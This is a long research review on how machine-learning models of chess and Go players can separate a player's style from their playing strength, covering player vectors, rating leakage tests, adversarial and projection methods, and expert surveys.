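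The full system still got 86% without the openings, which suggests that it recognises how people decide in unfamiliar positions, but an experiment in the supplement complicates this. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a second version without the first part of each game. Tested on the later moves of 232 players, it identified 39% of them, while the main system identified 99%. The second version also had fewer moves to learn from, so the gap is not entirely due to openings. But the main system apparently uses what it learned about openings even when the test hides them. This is plausible because an opening leaves a pawn structure that can last for most of the game.

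The vectors support this explanation. Even when the system computes them from later moves, they still group players by their favourite first move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also split individual players' games as White into those that opened with the king's pawn and those that opened with the queen's pawn. On average, the vectors for one player's two sets of games were as far apart as the vectors for two different players.

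They take the grouping by openings as a sign that the vectors capture stylistic preferences. A lasting preference between two equally good openings does count as style, but people copy such preferences from books, coaches and friends, so it may reveal little about how they play once they have to choose moves on their own. Much of what makes a player recognisable may therefore be neither skill nor style in the sense that interests most chess players.

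### Where the strong players are

The better evidence that these vectors contain strength comes from a test on much stronger players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues collected games by players on the leaderboards of Lichess and Chess.com, including the world champion. The system, which had trained only on amateurs, identified 30.8% of 408 such players from a pool of 2,157 without using the opening moves. When they added the 2,844 amateurs to the pool, accuracy fell to 30.1%, a loss of about three players.

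Almost none of the amateurs' vectors were the closest match for anyone. Many would have been if they had been scattered among the strong players' vectors, so the two groups must occupy different regions, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues conclude. The obvious difference between the groups is strength.

The amateurs and strong players also differed in ways other than strength. The amateur games were all blitz games on Lichess. The strong players' games came from two websites and covered all time limits, with a tendency towards faster ones. Strong players also choose different openings from amateurs, and the system is sensitive to openings. We would expect this separation if the vectors encode strength, but a comparison that matched the time limits and websites would be more convincing.

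The low accuracy within the strong group also has several possible causes. The strong players' games may be more alike, or a system trained on amateurs may miss the differences between them. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues restored the openings, the system identified 55% of the strong players and the simple five-move method identified 65%, so the system was missing some information that a plain count of moves captures.

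### Strength inside move-prediction models

Estimating a player's strength helps a model predict moves, because a player who has already blundered twice is more likely to blunder again. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) showed that a small language model estimates strength without being instructed to. The model learned one character at a time from the text of 16 million Lichess games, which included the moves but not the players' ratings.

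Karvonen then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the numbers inside a network. Using the model's internal state between turns 25 and 35, a probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%, because even random weights pass on some information about the text. Estimating the exact rating was harder, with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for the random network, even though most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900.

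A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, Karvonen averaged the model's internal state over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and called the result a skill vector. Subtracting this vector while the model played against the weakest setting of Stockfish cut its win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. The drop alone could mean that the change had simply damaged the model, although over 98% of its moves were still legal.

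Adding the vector is the more informative test, because damaging a program rarely makes it play better. The added vector raised the win rate only slightly, to 72.3%, in games from the normal starting position, but raised it from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the model inferred from the random moves that the players were weak and predicted weak moves to match, until the skill vector corrected the estimate.

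Maia-2 receives the ratings as an input, so it doesn't have to guess them. *Playing Dumb* examines what the rating changes inside the model, using more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at its highest. The paper trains probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. Their accuracy was about 96% and barely changed across the 11 rating settings. When Maia-2 imitates a weak player who overlooks a threat, the model still represents the threat internally.

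The researchers next retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share was still 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on the model's states at the highest rating. At weak settings, the model therefore still had most of the information needed to play well, and the rating mainly changed how that information affected the choice.

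This only partly resembles a drop in choice precision. The researchers trained a separate output layer for each concept, and a layer trained on one concept generally made play worse in positions that depended on another, so weak play did not come from a single factor. The 172 concepts also describe only the current position, and knowledge of long plans might behave differently. Still, inferring a player's knowledge or priorities from such a model's internal representations can be misleading, because the model can clearly represent a concept that the player it imitates would never notice.

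### The same patterns predict strength and style in Go

Researchers have measured both strength and style in Go using the same kind of description of a player's moves. *On Move Pattern Trends in a Large Go Games Corpus* counts how often a player uses each of the 500 most common move patterns. A pattern records the stones around a move, its distance from the edge, and whether the move captures or threatens to capture stones. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these counts vary most.

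The meaning of that direction depends on whose games are analysed. For amateurs, the study pooled the games at each rank, from 30-kyu (a beginner) to 4-dan (a strong amateur), and made one set of counts per rank. The main direction correlated almost perfectly with rank (0.979). This is less impressive than it sounds, because pooling averages out individual differences that might have rivalled strength. The study calls it trivial that strength is the main difference between groups sorted by strength.

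For about two dozen famous professionals, with one set of counts per player, the main direction correlated with style. Three strong players had rated the professionals on four scales from 1 to 10. The main direction correlated at about 0.53 with territoriality (a preference for small, safe territory over large, loose frameworks) and at 0.55 with thickness (how solidly someone plays). The second and third directions each correlated at 0.63 with the years when the professional was active.

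The same calculation on the same kind of data therefore finds strength in one sample and mostly style in the other. If a sample mixes beginners with professionals, the main direction almost certainly reflects strength, even if someone labels it "style". Choosing only professionals reduces the problem, but the study did not check whether the remaining differences in strength among them also followed the main direction.

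In *Evaluating Go Game Records for Prediction of Player Attributes*, Moudřík, Baudiš and Neruda (2015) added further measurements and tested how well each predicted strength and style. For players from 20-kyu to 6-dan, the typical error in predicting strength was 2.7 ranks, compared with 7.5 for always guessing the average. For 25 professionals, the typical error in predicting style was 1.6 points on 10-point scales, compared with 2.2 for always guessing the average.

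Move patterns were the best predictor of both strength and style. The number of stones captured at each stage of the game helped to predict strength, but predicted style slightly worse than guessing the average did. Moudřík and colleagues had included it because beginners tend to capture stones whenever they can. How close to the edge people played predicted style almost as well as move patterns did, but strength much less well. The strength figures come from amateurs on a Go server and the style figures from professionals. If these differences held within a single group of players, they would help researchers choose measurements that better separate strength from style.

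The style result also has a recognition problem. Moudřík and colleagues divided each professional's games into 12 samples and gave all 12 the same expert marks. They then split the samples randomly into training and test sets, so the training set would nearly always have included other games by each professional in the test set. A network could lower its error by recognising the player and repeating the marks, without learning what an aggressive game looks like.

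Moudřík and colleagues built a website that estimates strength and style from games that ordinary players submit, and thousands have used it. They warn that their style predictor learned only from very strong players and may not work for weak ones, who might not have a consistent style. The predictor may therefore assign a beginner a style based on mistakes that beginners typically make.

### How later player vectors treat strength

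Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, learned vectors for 47,864 Lichess players. Unlike McIlroy-Young and colleagues' system, theirs can also play like each player. It adds 32 shared sets of adjustments to one network that predicts moves for everybody, and can mix them differently in each of eight parts. A player's "style vector" is the 256 numbers that determine the mixture. Given 100 games, the system picked the right player from all 47,864 in 94.4% of cases.

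The shared network receives only the board, not the ratings, so anything that distinguishes a player rated 1,100 from one rated 1,900 must go into the style vector. Omi and colleagues confirmed this with 100 pairs of a weaker and a stronger player. They moved the weaker player's vector towards the stronger player's in small steps, and at each step had the adjusted model play 1,000 games against the stronger player's model. The win rate rose roughly in a straight line until the two were level. They had to be level at the end because their vectors were then identical, but the steady rise before that shows that the vector can be used to set strength gradually.

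Omi and colleagues present this as a useful feature because it produces opponents at any level. The style vectors raised top-1 accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%, but some of that gain may come from learning how strong each player is, which a rating-conditioned base model would already have as an input. Omi and colleagues report no test among players of equal rating and no measurement of how much rating information the vectors carry.

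The same applies to Omi and colleagues' method for changing one aspect of a player's style. To make a player use the bishop pair more, they average the vectors of players who use it unusually often, subtract the average of all players, and add the difference to the player's vector. If those players are also stronger than average, the difference includes strength. They found only modest effects on the other features they measured, such as danger to the king, but they did not measure playing strength.

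The method also identified 86.7% of 1,000 players from a pool of 2,000 in Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football. How well someone controls the car affects nearly every input, so a test among equally skilled players would be even more useful there than in chess.

Frisoni and colleagues avoid most of the problem by choosing players of roughly equal strength. *Mixture of Masters* starts from Karvonen's chess language model and trains a separate copy on the games of each of ten grandmasters, whose ratings average 2,817. But this training made every copy stronger than the original, so an improvement over the original could reflect better chess in general rather than the player's style. Comparing the copies with one another on the same positions removes most of that effect.

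The differences that remain are small. On a grandmaster's unseen games, the copy trained on that player predicted an average of 1.7 percentage points more of the moves than the other copies did. The largest gap was 3.9 points, and one copy did very slightly worse than the others on its own player. The result was clearer when measured by negative log-likelihood, where the right grandmaster came first in nine cases out of ten. The advantage was greatest in the opening but continued through the middlegame and endgame, so memorised moves don't fully explain it.

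The copies still differ in strength. They scored between 57.8% and 65.6% against Stockfish's weakest setting, and the lowest-scoring copies had the fewest games to learn from. A difference between two copies can therefore reflect how many games each was trained on as well as how the two grandmasters play. Choosing players of equal strength also only allows comparisons within that group. Comparing a club player's style with a grandmaster's requires a vector built to exclude strength.

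## How can strength be taken out of a model of style?

The most developed method uses a model that is given the player's rating to predict as many moves as it can, then learns the player's style only from what that model fails to predict. In chess, this leaves little information about rating in the vectors learned for each player. Some skill can still remain in them, because a rating measures results, which depend on style as well as skill.

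### Matching players or matching moves

The simplest way to take strength out is to compare only players with similar ratings, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues and Frisoni and colleagues did. But this rules out comparisons between levels and leaves few people to compare at the highest ratings. In two years of Lichess games, Carlson found only 154 human players rated above 3,000 with enough moves to study.

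The ratings also have to come from the same kind of game. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that a Lichess player rated 1,800 in rapid games is significantly weaker than one rated 1,800 in blitz, where players have less time. Matching rapid players to blitz players by rating alone would therefore leave a difference in skill between them.

Another remedy is to keep all the players but compare only moves of nearly equal value. Frisoni and colleagues observe that style cannot show in a forced position, where only one move is correct.

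How close the values must be depends on the player. The weak and strong attackers described earlier have precisions of 1 and 5 and share a taste that doubles the odds of attacking. If an analyst keeps only positions where the engine rates the attacking and quiet moves within 0.1 pawns of each other, the attack can still be 0.1 pawns worse. In that case, the weak player chooses it 64% of the time and the strong player 55%. The strong player still looks less aggressive, although the gap in value seems negligible. A tighter limit shrinks this error but leaves fewer positions to study.

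The filter also discards every choice in which a player accepts a weaker move because it is of a kind they prefer, such as a slightly unsound sacrifice. Those choices are needed to measure taste if it is defined as how much advantage, in pawns, a player will give up for a preferred kind of move. For weak players, the filter discards other useful data too, because a choice between moves that differ in value by a pawn shows almost as much about their taste as a choice between equal moves.

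### Learning only what the rating does not predict

The method that Carlson published in June 2026 uses all the players and all their moves. Carlson starts with a rating-conditioned base model and freezes it so that further training cannot change it. Carlson then fits a vector of 32 numbers for each player, which can only adjust the base model's predictions. The score of a move m is

score(m) = b(m, r) + σ√32 × (φ(m) · u)

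Here b(m, r) is the frozen model's score for move m when the player's rating is r. The player vector is u, and φ(m) is a vector of 32 numbers that a second, smaller network produces to describe the move in its position. The model scales both vectors to length 1, so their dot product, φ(m) · u, runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Dot products between unit vectors with this many entries tend to be small, and the factor √32 compensates for that. The number σ sets how much the adjustment counts. It is learned in training and is the same for every player. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

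Suppose σ is 0.25, and a player's vector has a dot product of 0.3 with a pawn storm and −0.1 with a quiet rook move. The vector then raises the log-odds of the pawn storm over the rook move by 0.25 × 5.66 × 0.4, or 0.57. If the base model gives each move a 50% chance, the vector raises the player's probability of choosing the pawn storm to 64%.

Each player's vector is trained only on residuals, the differences between what the player does and what the base model predicts. Suppose the base model predicts that players rated 1,500 will play the pawn storm in 20% of suitable positions, and one of them plays it in 30%. The extra ten percentage points pull that player's vector towards pawn storms. If the base model is right about players rated 1,500 on average, the residuals across the group average to zero, so training does not push the vectors to encode the rating they share.

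Giving every style vector the same length also helps, because higher precision would otherwise tend to make the vector longer. Ability can still affect the direction, since a vector can point towards moves that happen to be good.

Carlson tested for rating leakage by trying to predict each player's rating from their vector. The predictions accounted for 6% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.06), which made the typical error only 3% smaller than guessing the average rating for everybody. When Carlson shuffled the ratings among the players, R² was −0.01, meaning the predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average.

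A vector of random numbers would also pass this test, so low leakage is useful evidence only if the vector holds other information. In June it held very little. Carlson could re-identify players from their vectors 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance, but systems built to identify players do far better. The vectors also raised top-1 accuracy by less than the margin of error. One possible reason is the scaling, which gives even a player with no marked preferences a full-length vector whose direction is mostly noise.

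### The July revision

In July, Carlson published a revised system called MATILDA, which adds more to the base model before using any player vector. A frozen Maia-3 first picks its 16 most likely moves, which include the move the human played more than 99% of the time. For players above 2,800, and for some others, Stockfish then evaluates those 16 moves. A small network compares the moves and adjusts each one's score. The adjustments start at zero, so before training the system reproduces Maia-3 exactly.

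Carlson froze this network as well before fitting the 32-number vectors for about 7,000 players rated above 2,500. The vector is now an input to the network, so its effect can vary with the position. Carlson replaced the player's vector with a shared "generic" one in a tenth of the training examples. The value of knowing who is playing is then how much the personal vector improves on the generic one for the same moves.

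Carlson again tried to recover ratings, this time with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that limits the size of its coefficients. For players above 2,500, R² was 0.16. Carlson also fitted vectors for 3,922 club players rated from 1,000 to 2,500, leaving the rest of the system unchanged, and got an R² of 0.12.

R² is relative to how much the ratings vary, and they vary much less among players above 2,500, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the strong players' vectors contain more information about strength. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 350 points among the club players and 120 among the strong ones, the regression's predictions have a standard deviation of about 120 points for club players and 50 for strong ones. Neither July figure is directly comparable with the 0.06 from June, since both the model and the players had changed.

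MATILDA's vectors do hold information about individuals. Among players rated above 2,500, the personal vector lowered negative log-likelihood by 0.41% overall, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. But it improved predictions for only 61.5% of the players with at least 100 test moves. The improvement was 1.35% in the first few moves of the game and much smaller afterwards. It was also larger for castling and quiet pawn moves than for checks. So a good part of what remains after removing strength is probably opening repertoire.

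*Amadeus* supports both conclusions with a different kind of test. It models eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, in two ways. One replaces the base model's code for the player's rating with a personal vector. The other keeps the rating in the base model and adds a vector using Carlson's June equation. The models learned only from the players' games against opponents outside the group. The study then compared thousands of games between the models with 1,609 real games between the eight players.

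The comparison uses total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

| Distance from the real games | No player vectors | Vectors that replace the rating | Vectors added to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, draws and losses | 0.16 | 0.150 | 0.163 |
| Openings played | 0.55 | 0.537 | 0.437 |

Adding vectors to the base model made the openings much more realistic but didn't change the results. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight added vectors to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best. Vectors that replaced the rating affected results more, as expected if they can also adjust strength.

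However, the added vectors had less opportunity to change results because they could only reorder the base model's five most likely moves. In both versions, a Stockfish-based adjustment also discouraged bad moves. Each pair of players had met in only 25 to 131 real games. *Amadeus* estimates that samples this small account for much of the remaining distance in openings and may also account for part of the improvement.

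MATILDA gave a less encouraging result for the board game Go. Its frozen base model takes an amateur's rank or a professional's era as input, and adding personal vectors barely changed the prediction error for strong amateurs (by 0.04% or less). Carlson concludes that this protocol does not measurably separate style from strength in Go. However, the amateurs contributed only seven or eight training games each, on average, and the Go models trained on far fewer moves than the chess models. Moudřík and colleagues could predict experts' style ratings of Go professionals from the players' moves, so lack of data seems a likelier explanation than lack of style.

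### When the base model misreads ratings

The method removes strength only where the base model accurately predicts typical play at each rating. Suppose it makes the same predictions for players rated 2,700 and 2,900, although those rated 2,900 overlook fewer tactics. The players rated 2,900 then all differ from the predictions in the same way. Training encodes this shared difference in their vectors, so their rating can be recovered from the vectors.

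Maia-3 has this weakness above 2,600. To represent all levels equally, Monroe and colleagues sorted its training games into bands by the players' average rating: one band below 600, twenty 100-point bands from 600 to 2,600, and one band above 2,600. All games above 2,600 therefore supply about as much training data as games between 1,500 and 1,600.

Maia-3 still receives the exact rating, but it has few training games from which to learn how play differs between 2,700 and 3,200. Carlson tested the effect of rating by varying the players' ratings in three fixed positions. In a middlegame position, raising both players' ratings to 3,200 cut the probability of the most likely move from 65% to 27%, a change with little support in the training data. In the other two positions, the predictions changed only slightly.

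Better training of the base model reduced leakage, as expected from this explanation. After Carlson gave MATILDA a final round of training on players rated above 3,000, R² fell from 0.19 to 0.16 for the strong players and from 0.14 to 0.12 for the club players. These differences are small, and each version comes from a single training run.

Other models have coarser rating inputs. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, grouped ratings into categories because playing behaviour doesn't change linearly with rating, and put everyone above 2,000 into one category. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, used that category as the starting point for modelling 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Karpov and Kasparov. They froze Maia-2 and adjusted a separate copy of the category's numerical code for each player.

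Each resulting vector has to account for every difference between a player like Karpov and an ordinary Lichess player rated above 2,000, and much of that difference is strength. Sogliuzzo and colleagues wanted to imitate the players and did not try to remove strength from the vectors. The vectors raised average top-1 accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5%, but the increase does not show how much of it reflects style.

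### Engines among the players

A rating-conditioned model can also learn the wrong thing about a rating because some of the accounts at that rating belong to chess engines or to people cheating with one. Lichess lets engines play rated games under a BOT title, and it flags accounts that break its rules, including those that cheat with an engine. Carlson looked up the accounts in the data and found that 1,127 had the BOT title and 1,777 had been flagged.

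These accounts made up 12 to 42% of the raw data between 2,800 and 2,900, 59 to 77% between 2,900 and 3,000, and 76 to 98% above 3,000. The club data contained essentially no BOT accounts. Carlson excluded all engines and flagged accounts from training and testing, which removed 21.5% of the raw data overall.

Without this step, a base model would learn that players rated 3,000 calculate like engines. The vectors of real grandmasters would then reflect how far their calculation falls short of an engine's, which a reader might mistake for a human style. If Maia-3 was trained on such games, its predictions for the highest ratings already have this problem. Some cheats also escape detection, so even the cleaned data may include a little engine play.

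### Starting a new player from an average

A system cannot fit a vector for a player whose games it doesn't have. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. When Carlson started new players' vectors from zero and fitted them to ten moves, predictions were 0.79% worse than with the generic vector. The predictions were equally good at about 60 moves, or two games, and the fitted vectors' predictions were 0.94% better after 500.

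Tang and colleagues developed a faster method, Maia4All, in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. They first retrained Maia-2 on "prototype" players, who had long game histories and came in equal numbers from 11 rating groups. A new player's vector can then start in one of two ways. The strength-informed start copies the vector for the player's rating group. In the prototype-informed start, a network uses the player's moves to find the most similar prototypes and averages their vectors, weighting the closest matches more heavily.

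After fitting to 800 positions, or about 20 games, top-1 accuracy was 53.2% with the prototype-informed start and 52.5% with the strength-informed one, so similarity of play was a better starting point than rating alone. But the prototype-informed vectors still reflected strength. When Tang and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, the vectors formed a line from weaker to stronger players.

Carlson tried starting each new club player from the average vector of players in the same 250-point rating band. Carlson calls these averages prototypes, but they are closer to Tang and colleagues' strength-informed start, because only the new player's rating determines which average they get. The cold start disappeared, and predictions before any fitting were 0.81% better than with the generic vector. But the R² for guessing a player's rating rose from 0.12 to 0.48, which is high enough to reduce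 the typical error by 28%.

Strength is much easier to detect in the average of a band's vectors than in the individual vectors, even when those leak little. Averaging cancels out the individual differences between players in the band and leaves what they share, including any small trace of their strength. This is partly why the Go study that pooled amateurs by rank found an almost perfect correlation with strength. Every new player in a band also starts with the same vector, so the band is easy to identify from a player's vector until fitting has moved it some distance from that starting point.

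The 0.81% gain came from a vector that contained nothing about the individual, yet it was most of the 0.94% gained by fitting 500 of the individual's own moves. The generic vector comes from players above 2,500, so a band average may mainly correct for what club players have in common. A personal vector can make the same correction, so better predictions don't prove that it has learned anything about the individual.

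### Removing rating from the vector directly

In June, Carlson did not claim that the residual design was guaranteed to remove strength from the vector, and named two further measures to use if the vector still contained information about rating.

One is an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the player's rating from the vector during training. The player vectors then have two goals, to predict moves well and to make the adversary fail. Training them minimises

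(error in predicting moves) − λ × (the adversary's error in predicting rating)

while the adversary trains to reduce its own error. A higher λ puts more weight on hiding the rating. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the vector appears to contain no information about rating.

Information can remain in a representation even when an adversary trained to detect it does no better than chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used an adversary to remove demographic information about writers from a network's representation of their text. By the end of training, the adversary was at chance, but a new classifier trained on the same representations recovered the information substantially more often than chance. The network had learned to defeat one particular adversary without removing the information.

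The other method is projection. A researcher fits a linear model that predicts rating from the vectors, finds the direction in which predicted rating rises fastest, and removes each vector's component along it. This works cleanly if strength has its own direction. If strong players also share certain tastes, the linear model will use those tastes to predict rating, and the direction will mix strength with taste.

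Suppose each vector has just two numbers, one for leftover strength and one for taste for attack. In this sample the two are correlated, so the direction that predicts rating is (0.8, 0.6). A player with no leftover strength and a taste for attack of 1 has the vector (0, 1), which has a component of 0.6 along that direction. Removing that component leaves (−0.48, 0.64). The projection has removed 36% of the player's taste for attack and introduced a strength deficit.

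*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that errors like this can occur even under favourable conditions. In its setting, some features identify the unwanted concept perfectly, and others serve a useful task correlated with that concept. A linear classifier trained to detect the concept can still use some of the useful features, because they let it separate the hardest cases by a wider margin. Projection then damages the useful features, and repeating it enough times can erase everything. Adversarial training can also fail, by settling on a representation that defeats the adversary but still contains the concept.

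Their experiments, mostly on text, supported this. As the correlation grew stronger, projection removed more useful information, until the main classifier was guessing at random. Even when the original classifier did not use the unwanted concept, projection produced a classifier that either used it or was less accurate.

The proofs concern yes-or-no labels, whereas ratings are numerical, and none of these studies applied either measure to chess vectors. But the proofs depend on a correlation between what the researcher wants to remove and what they want to keep, and style and strength are very likely correlated.

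The same work limits what Carlson's leakage figures can show. An R² of 0.06 or 0.16 means only that one linear method recovered little. Suppose one of the 32 numbers is high for both beginners and masters, and low for everyone in between. A linear regression would find almost no slope and give an R² near zero, though the number easily separates masters from average players. Conversely, if strong players share some tastes, a vector containing only taste would still partly predict rating, so a positive R² would not prove that the vector contained skill.

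A more direct test is to keep the rating input fixed, have the model play with different players' vectors, and measure its strength with each. Omi and colleagues did something similar with their style vectors and found that they could adjust strength gradually. The results table in *Amadeus* is the closest to such a test for Carlson's equation, but it covers only elite players.

### Style can change a rating

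Both matching and the residual method treat rating as a measure of skill. But a rating comes from results, and a player's style can affect those. Suppose an attacking style costs players 100 rating points, because some of their attacks fail:

rating = calculating skill − 100 (for attackers only)

Suppose an attacking style lowers a player's rating by 100 points. An attacker rated 1,500 then calculates like a non-attacker rated 1,600, who would score about 64% against a non-attacker rated 1,500. If a researcher compares attackers and non-attackers with the same rating, the attackers will be better at finding tactics. Matching on rating creates this difference, which could be mistaken for part of the attacking style. Among all players, attackers might calculate no better than anyone else. Statisticians call this collider bias. It occurs when holding something fixed makes two factors that influence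 it appear related.

A rating-conditioned base model has the same problem. If half the players rated 1,500 are attackers, the model learns to predict calculation at a level of about 1,550. Every attacker at that rating calculates better than predicted and every non-attacker worse, so their vectors can encode this gap along with the difference in taste. No test for rating leakage would detect this, because these players all have the same rating. R² could be exactly zero even if the vectors separated good calculators from bad ones.

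Chess offers some evidence that style alone can change results. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network to play in whatever style the user describes. One measurement is the "attack gap", the network's rating when told to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material, minus its rating with no instruction. The network is the same in both cases, so any difference comes from how it plays under the instruction. A network that follows the instruction literally will give up pieces without a plan and lose to an accurate engine.

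Badanin therefore takes a large negative gap as a sign that the network follows the instruction, but considers the measure unreliable because bad play can produce the same gap. An instruction to attack at all costs is also far more extreme than most human players' tastes.

Among humans, a style may lower a player's rating by much less than 100 points. The openings that Park studied changed White's score by about two percentage points, which corresponds to 14 rating points if a player gets such a position in every game. A bias of that size would hardly matter when comparing beginners with masters, but it could matter among players of nearly equal rating, where the differences that researchers attribute to style are also small.

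Whether the attacker in the example is "really" a 1,500 or a 1,600 depends on what the player wants, which the rating doesn't show. If the player wants only to win, launching attacks that fail is a weakness, and 1,500 is a fair measure of their competence. If the player also enjoys attacking and accepts some losses for it, 1,500 understates their competence by the 100 points they give up to play the way they like.

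The residual method also removes any style that players of the same strength share. Tang and colleagues designed Maia-2's rating categories partly because players within a skill level may have similar playing styles, strategies and common mistakes. A base model that learns what is typical at a rating learns all of these together. If most players above 2,500 like to exchange queens when they are ahead, the base model will predict those exchanges, and the players' vectors won't show the preference. This happens whether they exchange queens because it wins games or because they enjoy simple positions.

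Each vector therefore describes how a player differs from others of the same rating, much as a growth chart compares a child's height with the heights of other children the same age. A player who climbs from 1,200 to 2,400 and gives up wild attacks, as most players do, could keep the same vector throughout. A club player and a grandmaster with identical vectors may attack at very different rates.

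## Do the strongest players still have a style?

The strongest players probably still have a style, but it has little visible effect on their moves. Giving a model an elite player's identity only slightly improves its predictions of that player's moves. The improvement is largest in the opening, and part of it may come from differences in skill.

### Does better play leave less to choose?

One view is that style depends on imperfection. If a position has a best move, stronger players find it more often, and a perfect player would always play it, regardless of taste. Karpov's claim to look only for the best move reflects this idea. The softmax model supports it if taste adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, because differences in move quality then outweigh taste as precision rises.

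The opposing view is that many positions have several good moves, and a player can choose among them by taste without playing any worse. Frisoni and colleagues point out that even Karpov admitted that he preferred clear positional lines to tactical complications. When the two were equally good, this preference did not weaken his play.

The disagreement is partly about what "best" means. If someone worked out the result of every chess position under perfect play, each move could be rated only as a win, a draw or a loss. Computers have already done this for endgames with seven pieces or fewer, where many drawn positions have several moves that keep the draw. A perfect player could choose freely among them, but a player who hopes to beat a human opponent would pick the one that is hardest to answer, and there may be only one such move.

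Perfect play is still hypothetical. On Lichess, players rated above 2,800 choose Stockfish's first-choice move only about half the time, according to Carlson. Some of their other moves are equally good and some are mistakes, so these players have room for both style and distinctive weaknesses.

### What chess experts believe

Frisoni and colleagues surveyed 50 people about this. They recruited mainly at a tournament that the University of Bologna held in September 2025, where 18 universities from ten countries each fielded a team of four. The respondents came from all 18 universities and also included arbiters and independent experts. Some people answered afterwards in an online survey, which was also open to chess club members who had not attended. The universities sent strong players, including some national champions, but the respondents were not a sample of elite grandmasters.

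Ninety-two percent of respondents said that playing style exists. They were asked whether they accepted style, defined as recurrent preferences in choosing moves, or believed that only the search for the best move matters. A player can have such preferences and still search for the best move, so the 92% may overstate how many people reject Karpov's view.

Support was weaker for the idea that the very best players have a style. Asked whether even a modern elite grandmaster has a dominant style, 61% agreed, 26% were neutral and 13% disagreed. And 70% agreed that style would lose its meaning if chess were solved. Roughly six in ten or more must therefore have believed both that style exists today and that perfect play would make it meaningless.

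Frisoni and colleagues also asked respondents to label the ten grandmasters in their study as attacking, positional, solid or creative. Respondents largely agreed on only four: Anand, Nakamura and Vachier-Lagrave as attacking, and Caruana as positional. On average, 19% said they could not assign a style. The other six may still have strong individual habits that these four broad categories don't capture. The agreement on the first four is also weak evidence, because respondents labelled famous names rather than anonymous games and could have relied on reputation.

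One commenter saw style in how players think, contrasting Gukesh and Ding Liren, two recent world champions who rely heavily on calculation, with Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, who rely more on intuition. Two players could differ in this way and still play identical moves. The time they spend on each move might reveal the difference, but the game records that Frisoni and colleagues used do not include move times.

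### How much knowing the player helps

Carlson measured how much MATILDA's prediction error falls when it uses a player's own vector instead of a generic one for the same moves. If style fades as play improves, this reduction should shrink as ratings rise.

| Rating | Gain from knowing the player | Stockfish evaluations available |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–1,250 | 1.39% | None |
| 2,250–2,500 | 0.28% | None |
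| 2,500–2,600 | 0.29% | Rapid games only |
| 2,600–2,700 | 0.29% | Rapid games only |
| 2,700–2,800 | 0.25% | Rapid games only |
| 2,800–2,900 | 0.47% | All games |
| 2,900–3,000 | 1.46% | All games |
| Above 3,000 | 1.12% | All games |

Among club players, the gain falls steadily from 1.39% to 0.28%, which fits the view that style disappears as players improve. Carlson concludes that style is most visible at low ratings because the range of reasonable moves is widest there.

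Part of the decline may instead reflect how much each rating band differs from the players used to compute the generic vector. Those players are all rated above 2,500, so the vector probably suits a player rated 1,000 less well than one rated 2,400. Comparing each player's vector with the average for their own band would remove this effect.

Above 2,500, the gain stays level until 2,800 and then rises. This seems to contradict the idea that style fades near the top, but the figures above and below 2,500 come from different procedures. For club players, Carlson fitted only the vectors and froze the layer that turns a vector into changed predictions, which had already been trained on players above 2,500. For those stronger players, the layer and the vectors were trained together, which makes larger gains easier to achieve because the layer could adapt to whatever distinguished those players.

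All the players above 2,500 had the same procedure, so the change of procedure cannot explain the rise from 2,800 onwards. Skill is a likelier cause, because a personal vector can correct Maia-3's poor predictions of how play differs between high ratings. Carlson accepts that the gains at grandmaster level reflect some skill as well as style.

The rise also begins where Stockfish's evaluations become available for all games. With them, a vector can encode how closely a player follows the engine, which is largely a matter of accuracy. When Carlson added evaluations for another 4.5 million training moves and retrained an earlier version of the system, the gain between 2,800 and 2,900 rose from 0.16% to 0.35%. This fits the skill explanation, although a better measure of quality could also help the model recognise taste.

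Personal vectors improve predictions by 0.74% even on moves that differ from Stockfish's first choice, which Carlson takes as a clean sign of style. But differences in accuracy alone could produce this improvement. Suppose one player chooses the engine's move 60% of the time and another 40%, while the generic vector predicts 50% for both. Vectors containing only those two rates would lower negative log-likelihood by an average of 0.02 on the engine's moves, most of which the first player made, and by the same amount on the other moves, most of which the second player made.

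The gains at the top are also small in practical terms and were measured on few players. Above 3,000, personal vectors raise the typical probability the model gives to the move played from 40.3% to 40.7%. The test moves in that band come from 105 players, ten of whom made 39% of the moves.

With the generic vector, MATILDA's predictions of Magnus Carlsen's moves were 6.2% better than Maia-3's, and with his personal vector they were 9.6% better. This was the largest increase among six grandmasters whose accounts are publicly known, but it is based on 373 moves. Carlsen's rating is also above 3,100, and Maia-3 represents the strength of such players poorly. For two of the other five grandmasters, the personal vector made predictions slightly worse.

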